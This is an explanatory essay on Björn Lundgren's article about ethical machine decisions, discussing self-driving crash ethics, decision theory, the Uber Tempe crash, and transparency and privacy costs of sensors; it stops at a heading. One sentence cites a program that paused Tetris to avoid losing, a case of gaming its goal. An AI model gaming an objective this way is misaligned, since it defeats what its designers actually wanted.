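# Björn Lundgren on ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem

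## Two ways to judge a machine's decision when the facts are uncertain

Björn Lundgren's *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem* is a philosophical article about how machines should decide when they lack some of the facts. The journal *Synthese* published it online on 30 August 2021, in volume 199. According to PAIR's staff page, *Dr. Björn Lundgren*, he took a doctorate at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2018 and now works on the ethics of AI and of information at PAIR, a research centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. He uses "machine decision" to mean the decision of any machine that turns inputs into outputs, though he mainly has AI systems in mind, such as self-driving cars, robots and software that supports human decisions. His thesis is that nobody can settle what such a machine ought to do without also settling what information it ought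 to have. He reaches it through an older dispute over whether moral philosophers can work out right and wrong in cases where all the facts are certain and leave the uncertainty to someone else.

A moral decision can involve two kinds of uncertainty. Under *moral uncertainty*, we do not know which principles should guide us, such as whether a car should put its passengers before people on the pavement. Under *factual uncertainty*, we do not know all the morally relevant facts or what the available actions would lead to, such as whether the shape at the kerb is a child or whether the car can still stop in time. Lundgren writes only about factual uncertainty. The term covers cases where we know the probabilities of the possible outcomes (decision theorists call this "risk") and cases where we do not. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that we rarely know exact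 probabilities outside textbook examples with fair dice and coins.

Most of the examples come from the debate on how a self-driving car should crash when a crash is unavoidable. Philosophers have borrowed from the trolley problem, a set of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone saves them by an act that kills one other person. In an *applied trolley problem*, a car replaces the trolley. Patrick Lin, an early writer on the subject, imagined a car that must hit either an 8-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. He argued that even very safe cars will sometimes crash, so their designers have to make ethical choices in advance. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, lists what such cases have in common: the car has exactly two options, the outcome of each is known, each distributes benefits and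 burdens among at least two parties, and neither satisfies them all. The dispute over method is about the assumption that the outcomes are known.

### The standard approach

Ethicists commonly handle factual uncertainty in two stages. They first ask what is right in idealised cases, where the facts are certain. They then take the values from those cases as given and use a theory of rational choice to work out what to do when the facts are uncertain, so they make ethical judgements only in the first stage. Lundgren calls this the *standard approach*, and his main example is Geoff Keeling's defence of trolley cases.

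Keeling thinks trolley cases are useful even if self-driving cars will never meet a real one, because they isolate which properties of an action bear on whether it is permissible. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes well enough how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in many real gases, though no real gas is ideal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A car could brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but sparing the crowd. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would be morally required to hit him. Keeling finds that too demanding, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

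To show where risk comes in, he uses the orthodox model from decision theory. There is a set of possible worlds, $\omega_1, \ldots, \omega_n$, exactly one of which is the actual world. An action leads to some outcome $x_i$ in each world $\omega_i$. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a number for its moral value, and a credence function $cr$ gives the car's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a world is the actual one. The best-known rule for choosing is to maximise expected utility, which means taking the action with the highest value of

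$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i).$$

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a car approaches a crossing and its credence that a pedestrian will step out is 0.05. Driving on has a utility of −1,000 if the pedestrian steps out and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is −50. Braking hard has a utility of −10 either way, because it jolts the passengers and endangers the car behind. Braking therefore has the higher expected utility, as it would for any credence above 0.01.

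In this model, trolley cases are relevant only to the utility function $u$. They help to identify what it should track, such as harm, responsibility or fairness, and Keeling argues that this question is the same whether or not risk is present. We need to know what utility is before we can usefully calculate expected utility. He also defines outcomes very broadly, so that "the car killed a pedestrian" and "the car allowed a pedestrian to die" can be different outcomes with different values. The model can therefore reflect more than the number of deaths.

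Lundgren reads Keeling as endorsing expected utility maximisation. That may slightly overstate Keeling's position, since he introduces it as the best-known rule and his defence of trolley cases would also work with a different one. The defence does depend on the claim that the same properties matter in risky and riskless cases. Lundgren notes in a footnote that Keeling seems to take a different perspective in his later PhD thesis, so the 2019 article should not be treated as Keeling's settled view.

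### The uncertainty approach

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, rejects the two-stage division of labour. He finds no good reason to assume, as decision theorists do, that the value of a gamble follows from the probabilities of its outcomes and the value each would have if it were certain. Our judgements about outcomes that are certain are not always more reliable than our judgements about risky ones, and in many contexts we have more experience of the risky ones.

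Hansson's best example is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. Or the manager can release the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 risk of death. Sending the repairman gives 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas gives 10, so anyone who minimises expected deaths must send him. Hansson holds that a rational person may refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

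The usual argument for maximising expected utility is that it produces better outcomes in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. This argument should have some force for self-driving cars, because one piece of software makes the same kind of choice repeatedly across a whole fleet. Hansson himself accepts that a case can be made for maximising expected utility when regulating safety equipment in cars. But the long-run argument is about totals, so it doesn't answer the repairman's complaint, which is about who bears the risk.

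Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, brought Hansson's criticism into the debate about crashes. In their scenario, a heavy truck swerves into the path of a car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by driving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The scenario resembles a trolley case, except that the facts are uncertain. The car cannot determine the truck's exact speed or weight, or whether its driver is about to brake. It can only estimate how slippery the road is, how robust the pedestrian is and whether he will jump clear. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. They suggest that many people would think it wrong to swerve if this were certain to kill the man. Would they still think so if the chance were 10%, or 1%?

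But a defender of the standard approach can answer that question fairly easily. If the five passengers will certainly die unless the car swerves, and killing a bystander is 20 times as bad as letting one passenger die, then staying in the lane scores 5 for badness. Swerving scores 20 if the man is certain to die, 2 if the chance is 10% and 0.2 if it is 1%, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of killing him is below 25%. The weight of 20 could come from an idealised case and then be multiplied by whatever the probability is in the real one.

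So the example shows that probabilities matter, which Keeling never denied. Lundgren therefore separates two readings of Nyholm and Smids. On the weaker one, they ask only that ethicists include probabilities. He prefers the stronger one, on which risk is itself something to evaluate morally, because Nyholm and Smids rely on Hansson. He calls this stronger view the *uncertainty approach*. It holds that factual uncertainty changes the moral evaluation of a situation, so we have to judge the situation with its uncertainty included.

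Lundgren mentions an intermediate position in a footnote but sets it aside for simplicity. On this position, risk needs a moral evaluation, but not a new one in each context. We would settle the idealised cases first, then settle the ethics of risk separately, once for all contexts, and combine the two. This is a more serious rival than a footnote suggests, because several of the arguments against the standard approach do not refute it.

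Lundgren is closer to the critics in this dispute. In the same year, Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021) criticised the field's narrow focus on improbable dilemmas in *Self-Driving Vehicles*. Nyholm, one of the original critics, has since become more conciliatory. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), Nyholm recommends combining several methods in ethics and argues that comparing crashes with trolley cases is always of some use, if only because spelling out the differences shows what matters in real crashes.

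### How much risk is acceptable?

Lundgren gives three reasons for preferring the uncertainty approach. One, that a machine may lack a relevant fact altogether, belongs with his account of inputs. Another is that choices about risk raise their own moral questions, such as whether people have a right not to be exposed to risk and whether it matters how fairly risks and rewards are distributed. In his example, how fast a car may drive depends on how reliably it can tell pedestrians, dogs, trees and other vehicles apart and avoid them. To set a speed, someone must make a moral decision about how much doubt about the car's ability to do this is acceptable in the situation.

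He illustrates the danger with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Investigators concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. But the automated system also failed. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle, and did not identify her as being in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the collision.

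Choosing a speed looks like a standard expected-utility problem. Driving faster saves time, poor recognition makes a crash more likely, and the best speed changes with the circumstances while the values stay fixed. The speed example therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself, and Lundgren needs a case in which the risk matters morally beyond the harm it may lead to.

One driving policy might expose a single resident of a narrow street to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, while another exposes each of 1,000 residents to a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 under both policies, so they are equally good if utility counts only deaths. Yet many people would think it unfair to put the whole risk on one person, especially if that person gains nothing from it.

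Keeling could reply that an expected utility calculation can account for this objection, since his outcomes can include facts about fairness and about how an outcome came about. Let $D$ be the badness of a death, $f$ the badness of exposing someone to the 1 in 1,000 risk, and $g$ the badness of exposing someone to the 1 in 1,000,000 risk, whether or not anybody dies. The first policy then has an expected utility of $-0.001D - f$, and the second $-0.001D - 1000g$. Concentrating the risk is worse whenever $f$ is greater than $1000g$, that is, whenever the badness of exposing someone grows faster than the risk does.

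Idealised cases are not enough to determine $f$ and $g$. In a trolley case every outcome is certain, so nobody runs a risk that fails to materialise. We may learn from such a case that it is unfair to put many burdens on one person, and perhaps that lesson carries over to risky cases. But we can judge whether a risk that came to nothing was a burden only by thinking about risky cases. The reply therefore keeps expected utility but gives up the claim that idealised cases are enough. This is still not enough for Lundgren to establish the uncertainty approach, because someone who holds the intermediate view could fix $f$ and $g$ once and apply them everywhere.

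Hansson's own proposal, as Lundgren (2020) summarises it in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, is that people have a right against exposure to risk, which carries real weight but can be overridden. Hansson allows the override when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Applied to the two policies, this means asking whether each person exposed to the risk also benefits, which the sum leaves out. A thousand residents who all gain from safer traffic may each have reason to accept a tiny risk. But benefits to others alone would not justify exposing the single resident. Under ordinary expected utility they could, because a large enough gain to other people can justify any loss to one.

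Anyone who believes in such a right needs some condition of this kind. Without one, as Hansson observes, nobody could drive a car through a town where other people live. But the condition also makes context matter again, because whether a risk works to someone's advantage depends on who that person is and what else the traffic system does for them. This is the best support for judging risk case by case, but it is only as strong as the right itself, which some utilitarians would deny, as Lundgren concedes in the 2020 article.

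### The science-fiction presumption

The other reason concerns the machine, which is often assumed to have abilities no available car has. Lundgren named this habit the *science-fiction presumption* in 2020. His main example is Derek Leben, who proposed a crash algorithm inspired by the political philosopher John Rawls. The algorithm estimates everyone's chance of survival under each possible manoeuvre, then chooses the manoeuvre that gives the worst-off person the highest chance. Leben simply assumes that a car can make these estimates. Lin's choice between the girl and the grandmother has the same problem, because the car would have to recognise faces and look up personal information instantly, which would obviously intrude on people's privacy.

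Lundgren judged in 2020 that such abilities were far from those of current and near-future cars. Advances in technology could make that judgment out of date, but not his methodological complaint, which he repeats in the *Synthese* article. He argues that a rule written for a machine with one set of abilities is of very little use in working out what a machine with different abilities ought to do.

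Keeling largely agrees about Leben. He notes that a car may not even be certain how many people are involved in a collision, so there is no obvious reason to think it will know each person's chance of survival. He counts this as part of a decisive objection to using trolley cases to write crash algorithms. But he distinguishes a procedure for making decisions from an account of what makes a decision right. He wants to use trolley cases only for the account, which requires no assumptions about sensors and which engineers and philosophers can draw on when they design the car.

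Lundgren answers that applied ethics should yield something people can apply, and that Keeling does not explain how to get from the idealised case to a real policy. This is a fair complaint that the work is unfinished, but it does not prove that the work cannot be finished. An ethicist could follow the standard approach and still describe the car's abilities accurately, by giving it poor sensors and the vague credences that go with them. But the ethicist could not treat those abilities as fixed, because someone chose the sensors, and with better ones the same car might have been permitted to drive faster in the same street.

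## What a machine must know to decide rightly

Lundgren argues that sensors are part of the ethics of machine decisions. He starts by assuming that we know the correct moral theory in what Derek Parfit called the *fact-relative* sense, which concerns what would be right or wrong if we knew all the morally relevant facts. He also assumes that engineers can get an AI to apply this theory without error, so that it identifies the right action for any description of a situation. He thinks some ethical questions about the AI's decisions would still remain, because the description may leave out morally relevant facts.

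Suppose three factors, A, B and C, can matter morally, but the machine can take in only A and B. It will treat some morally different situations as the same and some morally equivalent situations as different. For illustration, let the badness of a situation be the sum of its scores for A, B and C. A situation that scores 1, 1 and 1 is worse than one that scores 1, 1 and 0, but the machine gives both a total of 2. A situation that scores 2, 1 and 0 is just as bad as the one that scores 1, 1 and 1, but the machine gives them totals of 3 and 2. Lundgren doesn't explain how equivalent situations could look different to the machine. This can happen only when a difference in C cancels out the difference in A or B, because a perfect theory would already ignore any difference that didn't matter.

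Lundgren imagines a car that must hit either a child or a grandmother. He stipulates that, given the car's speed and other features of the context, it ought to spare the grandmother, but that it ought to spare the child if the choice were between a child and some other adult. The car cannot tell grandmothers from other adults, so it spares the child and hits the grandmother. It does the wrong thing even though it correctly applies the right theory to the information it has.

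A missing fact leads to a wrong action only when it could change which action is best. If the correct ranking had put the child ahead of all adults, the missing fact would have made no difference.

Parfit also recognised an *evidence-relative* sense of "wrong", which depends on what the available evidence gives us reason to believe. The car may have done nothing wrong in that sense. A defender of the standard approach could say that we cannot ask more of any decision-maker, which seems fair to a human driver, who cannot choose which senses to have. But a car's evidence depends on what its makers built into it, so they cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that the car acted reasonably on the evidence it had.

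### The input-selection problem

Lundgren calls the resulting difficulty the *input-selection problem*. It asks which inputs a machine needs in order to decide ethically with enough certainty, and which inputs are acceptable given the harm that using them may do. He divides it into three linked questions:

1. What ought the machine to do, given its technical limits, and which inputs would it need to reach the right decision, or one that is close enough?
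2. How much uncertainty about its decisions can we accept, and which inputs would bring the uncertainty down to that level?
3. Which trade-offs are justified for the sake of reducing that uncertainty?

Lundgren describes the ethics of machine decisions as a "moving target", because all three questions depend on how the machine ought to be built. Suppose a car cannot reliably tell a person from a shadow at dusk. Its makers could slow it down, add a thermal camera or accept the uncertainty. With the camera, a higher speed might be permissible. But if the camera itself does some harm, perhaps they ought to leave it out, and then the car should slow down after all. So we can't work out what the car should do before deciding how to build it.

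In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Rebecca Davnall (2019) uses an example with a similar structure, which she attributes to Barbara Fried. A city is deciding whether to build a sports stadium, and construction carries a small risk of killing someone. The city has to decide how much to spend on safety equipment and procedures, and that spending changes the risk. If we ignore risk, the city seems instead to be weighing a few lives against a lot of entertainment. Davnall directs the example at Parfit, who recommended the two-stage method. Lundgren takes his notion of fact-relative rightness from Parfit, although they are on opposite sides of this dispute.

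Lundgren also calls his three questions a "trilemma", but his other phrase, a "triple-edged problem", fits better. A trilemma is normally a choice among three bad options, or a set of three goods of which we can have only two. Lundgren's questions are not alternatives, and sometimes we can answer all of them without giving anything up. He says the trade-offs are common but not necessary, and mentions chess programs as relatively harmless.

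### Can a probability stand in for a missing fact?

An obvious reply to the grandmother case is that the car can assign a probability to a fact it cannot observe, as Keeling's model allows. Take some invented weights, on which hitting the child does 10 units of harm, hitting a grandmother 12 and hitting any other adult 6. Let there be a 0.3 chance that the adult is a grandmother. The expected harm of hitting the adult is then

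$$0.3 \times 12 + 0.7 \times 6 = 7.8,$$

which is less than 10, so the car should hit the adult. If it could find out first, it would hit the child whenever the adult was a grandmother, and the adult otherwise. The expected harm would fall to

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 6 = 7.2.$$

Decision theorists call this difference of 0.6 the *value of information*. Finding out could be worth at most that much in a case like this, so an input is not worth having if its drawbacks exceed 0.6 per case, measured in the same units.

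More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the adult is a grandmother. Hitting the adult has an expected harm of $6 + 6p$, and perfect knowledge lowers this to $6 + 4p$, so the information is worth $2p$ when $p$ is below two-thirds. Above two-thirds, the car would hit the child without the information, and the value falls as $4(1 - p)$. The information is worth most at $p = 2/3$, where both options have the same expected harm, and nothing when the car is already certain whether the adult is a grandmother.

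The standard approach can still work when a fact is missing. Once someone has supplied the weights, we can use ordinary decision theory to work out which inputs are worth having, which addresses much of the input-selection problem. Lundgren replies that Keeling's method depends on known possibilities, whereas a machine may also face unknown ones and false information. The grandmother is a poor example of an unknown possibility, because car designers know that some adults are grandmothers.

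The answer is stronger for facts that nobody thought to model. An expected utility calculation includes only the possibilities that the designers listed, so they cannot use it to work out the value of learning about one they overlooked. They could add a catch-all category for "anything else", but they would still have to decide how cautious the car should be about it. Lundgren accepts that other principles of rational choice might cover such cases, but finds it hard to see how anyone could choose among those principles without answering ethical questions. That is plausible, though he gives little argument for it. He also links the difficulty to the *frame problem* in AI, the challenge of representing what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged, but he does not develop the connection.

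Decision theory can deal with false information if we know how often it is false. Suppose the car has a detector that labels adults as grandmothers or not and is right 80% of the time in both cases. When it gives the label "grandmother", the chance that the label is correct is about 0.63, which is still below two-thirds. The car should therefore hit the adult whatever the label, and the detector doesn't help. A car that took every label as true would have an expected harm of 7.88, slightly worse than the 7.8 it could achieve with no detector. A detector that is right 90% of the time would lower the expected harm to 7.54 if the car used it properly. Decision theory gives much less protection if the engineers have the error rate wrong, for example because they tested the detector in daylight and the car is driving at night.

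The figure of 0.6 is a total, and the people burdened by an input may not be those who benefit from it. Lundgren points out that a car tracks people nearby who get none of the benefits of using it and cannot properly opt out. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, make a similar complaint about crash statistics. They imagine automated vehicles that halve the total number of deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Society might well reject such vehicles despite the lower total. Koopman and Widen are concerned with physical danger, but losses of privacy can be just as unevenly distributed. A defender of expected utility could add a term for unfairness, as with unevenly distributed risks. But assigning a value to each input would then require a moral judgement, and Lundgren's thesis is that choosing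 inputs requires such judgements.

### Do personal properties matter?

The calculation also assumes that it matters morally whether someone is a grandmother. Davnall argues that a car does not need such facts. She considers a properly serviced car that detects an imminent collision and can either brake in a straight line or swerve while braking. It will hit something either way, but not another vehicle. She concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option.

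Her reason is that tyres have limited grip, which braking and steering must share. The two forces act at right angles, so steering does not reduce braking one for one, but a sharp swerve still uses a lot of grip. A car that swerves hard enough to miss something within its stopping distance will therefore brake less effectively, and anything it does hit, it will hit at a higher speed. In a study Davnall cites, a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. The car may also skid or spin, which makes it less likely to hit things head-on. According to another study she cites, a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 mph is 3% in a frontal impact but 25% when the car is struck from the side.

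Only a large difference between the possible victims could justify taking these extra risks, and the car would have to detect it. Davnall doubts that it could. Sensors cannot distinguish drunkenness from illness, and they may miss people standing behind others. Personal details would have to come from databases or from devices that pedestrians carry, which some people would find ways to fool. A crash is over in seconds, so the car could not wait until one was imminent to look anything up. Every car would have to gather information about everyone around it all the time, and people would lose privacy for a benefit that would come only in a very rare kind of crash.

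Davnall's "always" is too strong as a claim about physics alone. Tyre grip explains why swerving adds risk, but it doesn't establish that braking into twenty people is better than swerving towards one. For that second claim, she relies on what the car cannot know, such as how many people are really there and which way they will jump, so better sensors would weaken her case. She also limits the argument to single-vehicle crashes. This excludes Nyholm and Smids's truck scenario, in which she calls the question of whether to swerve "absurdly complex".

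Her method is closer to Lundgren's than her conclusion suggests. She works out what a car should do by asking what information it can safely have and what risks come with collecting it. This makes the grandmother a bad example of a useful input, but it supports the view that we must consider inputs and decisions together.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of experts appointed by the transport minister, objected on moral grounds to distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution. Its ninth rule strictly prohibits any such distinction when an accident is unavoidable. The German government took up the idea in its bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). Under the bill, a car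 that cannot avoid endangering one human life or another must not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

If the commission is right, the weights of 10, 12 and 6 should all be equal, and a car gains nothing by knowing who is a grandmother. But the commission's rules require other inputs. A car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people, so it has to tell a person from a dog. The commission also says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and such a car needs some idea of how many people are in each path. The commission itself said that the information needed to assess an accident's impact reliably did not yet exist.

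Lundgren says he uses the grandmother case, which he took from the existing debate, only as an example, so any morally relevant fact that the machine lacks could replace C. A machine can also use personal features as evidence without using them to rank lives. For example, a car might slow down near children because they are more likely to run into the road. The German rule would allow this because it applies only once an accident is unavoidable.

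### Missing inputs and unused ones

The 2018 crash in Tempe, a city that Lundgren misnames as "Temple", shows why a car needs to recognise what is in front of it even when nobody is ranking lives. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, shows how the system classified the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as the car approached:

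| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
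| 1.5 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the point Lundgren mentions, the system placed her only partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The car's system tracked the pedestrian across the road for more than five seconds but did not use those positions to infer that she was crossing. The car had a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system registered no sensor failure during the trip. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the record of where that object had been. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated anything classified as "other" as static. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who might intend to cross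 away from a crosswalk.

Uber already knew that people might cross away from crosswalks. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people doing this, and their training covered such hazards. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and to allow for jaywalkers, and neither change required a new sensor.

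Another design choice fits Lundgren's question about acceptable uncertainty better. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because the company worried about false alarms and expected the human operator to step in. More data might have made false alarms rarer, but someone would still have had to decide how much uncertainty justified delaying braking.

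A good decision requires the right inputs, and the machine must also use them. We could instead describe the discarded positions as a missing input to the part of the software that predicted her path, but this would be less clear. The input-selection problem would then cover most of software design rather than just the question of which information a machine should have.

A machine-learning system trained on enough examples might learn to recognise a grandmother even if engineers cannot say how to do so. Lundgren argues that it would still need information from which it can predict the property. If A and B have no statistical connection with C, no amount of training on A and B will help the machine to predict C. In the earlier example, it could not improve on the 0.3.

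But that is an extreme case. Camera images contain a lot of information that engineers never looked for, and a trained system may find clues in it that predict C fairly well. Machine learning can therefore reduce the need for new sensors, but it also makes it harder to say in advance what a machine can infer from a given sensor.

Lundgren adds that a trained system can have all the information it needs and still pursue its goal in an unwanted way. He mentions a program that paused Tetris to meet its goal of not losing, since the game otherwise continues until the player loses.

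## The grandma problem and the costs of adding inputs

When a machine lacks a fact it needs, its makers can try to supply that fact. Lundgren uses the grandmother again to show the drawbacks this can have, in an example he calls the *grandma problem*. He supposes that the right decision depends on whether someone is a grandmother, and asks how a car could find out.

The car could rely on its cameras alone to detect a human, which it has to do anyway, and then judge from the image whether the person is an old woman. This is fairly harmless, because the car does not need to know who she is. But the method is unreliable even if the car judges sex and age perfectly, since some grandmothers are young and some old women are not grandmothers. Such a guess may be useless, since with the weights used earlier, a detector that was right 80% of the time never changed the car's decision.

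A car that recognised faces and looked them up in a database might do much better. The database would have to cover almost everyone, because the car might hit anyone, and it would have to link each woman to her children and grandchildren. If the records were complete and the recognition was fast and accurate, the car would correctly identify grandmothers. It would also invade the privacy of everyone it passed, and a fleet of such cars would form a moving system of mass surveillance.

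No available car can do this, so Lundgren may seem to be making the same science-fiction presumption he criticises in other writers. He answers that he uses the imagined technology only to show what would be wrong with such inputs if they were possible, not to draw conclusions about how a car ought to act. The distinction is fair, because a warning about a surveillance system is most useful before anyone builds one, whereas a car can't use Leben's crash algorithm until it can estimate chances of survival.

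The sensor in the example is dangerous, but we can also imagine a harmless one, such as a device that people carry voluntarily and that transmits only the word "grandmother". The example therefore shows only that getting better information can have moral drawbacks, and we have to look at real machines to find out how often it does.

Lundgren claims only that such trade-offs are common, not that they are necessary. That is enough for him to conclude that an ethical evaluation must consider whether they arise. He thinks they affect many, perhaps most, machines with a sufficiently broad range of uses and abilities, though he does not say exactly how broad. A chess program largely avoids them because it needs only the rules and the state of the game, none of which is private.

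Most designers are in a harder position because they cannot list in advance every fact that might matter, so they have a reason to add a broad range of inputs. Lundgren discusses four drawbacks of doing so: it costs money, reduces transparency and privacy, and takes time.

The simplest cost is money, both for the sensor and for the computing power to process its data. Suppose a thermal camera costs €500 and a manufacturer fits it to 100,000 cars, for a total of €50 million. If the cameras prevent five deaths over the life of the fleet, preventing each death costs €10 million. Governments have long made such calculations about roads and seat belts, and Lundgren's argument does not require the problem to be new. He holds that a cost–benefit analysis contains moral judgements even when it follows a standard method, so a manufacturer that rejects the camera as too expensive has made a moral judgement.

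### Transparency

Lundgren argues that adding inputs generally makes a model larger, and therefore more complex and harder for people to understand. He draws on a 2018 survey by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues, who report that some researchers define a model's complexity as its size. Size can mean the depth of a decision tree or the length of a rule's condition. The rule "Brake if there is a person ahead" becomes longer if the car must also consider whether the road is wet and whether another vehicle is close behind.

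He distinguishes two things that people may want from a transparent system. *Explainability* means we can understand the decision or its justification, which people need when they appeal a legal decision or are asked to consent to a medical treatment. *Traceability* means we can follow a decision from input to output, which helps establish who is responsible when something goes wrong and how to prevent it from happening again. The investigators in Tempe had a good deal of traceability, since they could reconstruct how the car had classified Elaine Herzberg at each moment before the crash, but such a record does not explain why the software took her for a vehicle.

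Adding inputs doesn't always make a model much less transparent. The argument that it does is strongest for small models, where each new condition makes a visible difference. An image-recognition network with 25 million adjustable weights may need only a few thousand more to take in a thermal image alongside the usual colours. Nobody could interpret the network before, so the new input makes it hardly any less transparent.

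An extra input can even make a system easier to understand. A car with only an ordinary camera may need a large neural network to tell a person from a shadow at dusk. Adding a thermal camera might let the car make many of these distinctions with a short rule about warm objects, which would improve both accuracy and transparency. Lundgren cites work that describes a three-way conflict between transparency, accuracy and robustness, but whether they conflict depends on the task and on what the new input replaces.

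He concedes part of this, offering the link only as a rule of thumb and granting that we often need to understand the result rather than the whole model. A car could report that it braked because it detected a pedestrian, even if nobody understood how it detected her. But such a report can be misleading if it leaves out what actually caused the decision.

In a footnote, Lundgren discusses a different objection, from the ethicist Alex John London. London thinks it is a mistake to put explainability ahead of accuracy in areas of medicine where we do not understand the underlying causes, because patients may then go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests. Lundgren replies that he is asking only for a moral assessment of the trade-off, not a blanket requirement, and adds that an explanation may be strongly warranted when doctors disagree with the machine. London's objection is compatible with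 this, since he accepts that explainability and accuracy sometimes conflict and gives a reason to favour accuracy when they do.

### Privacy

Lundgren argues that a machine can threaten privacy even without using sensitive data such as faces and family records, because harmless data can reveal sensitive facts. His main example is a study of Facebook Likes by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They studied 58,466 American volunteers, who averaged 170 Likes each. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked, and entered 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 if not.

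The researchers then compressed the columns into at most 100 summary variables, using a technique that finds Likes which tend to occur together. From these variables they predicted each person's traits by regression. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the people and tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on everyone. The models could tell some groups apart very well:

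| Groups | Success rate |
|---|---|
| African Americans and Caucasian Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and heterosexual women | 75% |
| People whose parents had or had not separated before they were 21 | 60% |

Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page. The models relied on more popular and less obvious Likes, such as Britney Spears, so avoiding revealing pages would not have protected these users. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) later used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. The predictions correlated with actual incomes at up to 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation.

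The percentages in the table give the chance of correctly telling which person is which when we pick one at random from each group, so guessing would score 50%. Predictions of parental separation, which Lundgren lists among the facts that Likes can reveal, were therefore not much better than guessing.

A rate of 88% also does not mean that a model can reliably identify gay men. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. Suppose a model of about this quality labels 80% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men, it would correctly identify 34 of the 43 gay men but also label 191 heterosexual men as gay. Only about 15% of the men it labelled as gay would be gay. These errors do not make the model safe, because Kosinski and colleagues warn that even an incorrect prediction could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or life.

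The location data that cars collect can be at least as revealing as Likes. Lundgren (2025), in *On the Limits of the Data Economy*, points out that time-stamped positions can show where people live and work, who their friends are, whether they have a secret lover and how often they see a doctor.

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* contains a direct objection to worrying about such inferences. According to its "Inference Principle", anyone who has obtained information legitimately can infer whatever they want from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. If this is correct, a company would not violate that right by working out a passenger's religion from properly obtained travel data. But the company could still do wrong in other ways, and Lundgren draws on the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven for three further reasons to protect data.

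In *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data* (2009), van den Hoven sets aside the dispute over what privacy is and asks why we should protect personal data. One reason is *information-based harm*. Identity thieves and stalkers use personal data to find their victims, and the Nazis used the Dutch population register to find and deport Jews. Van den Hoven thinks it would be strange to describe that crime as a violation of privacy. Another is *informational inequality*. People trade their data for discounts and convenience, often without knowing what they have agreed to or whether they are getting a fair price.

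The remaining reason is *informational injustice*, an idea that van den Hoven bases on Michael Walzer's theory of justice. Walzer holds that different spheres of life, such as medicine, politics and commerce, have their own rules for distributing goods, and that an advantage in one should not give someone advantages in the others. Van den Hoven applies this to information. Patients may be happy for researchers to use their medical data to cure diseases, but not for a bank to use the data to refuse them a mortgage.

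Lundgren summarises informational injustice as the use of information to discriminate against someone. This is too narrow, because van den Hoven thinks people would object even to a transfer of information that benefited them, as when a librarian who has seen their cholesterol values recommends a book on low-fat meals. The broader idea fits cars better, because footage recorded to avoid hitting a pedestrian may cross into another sphere when an advertiser or employer obtains it, even if no one discriminates against her.

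### People who cannot opt out

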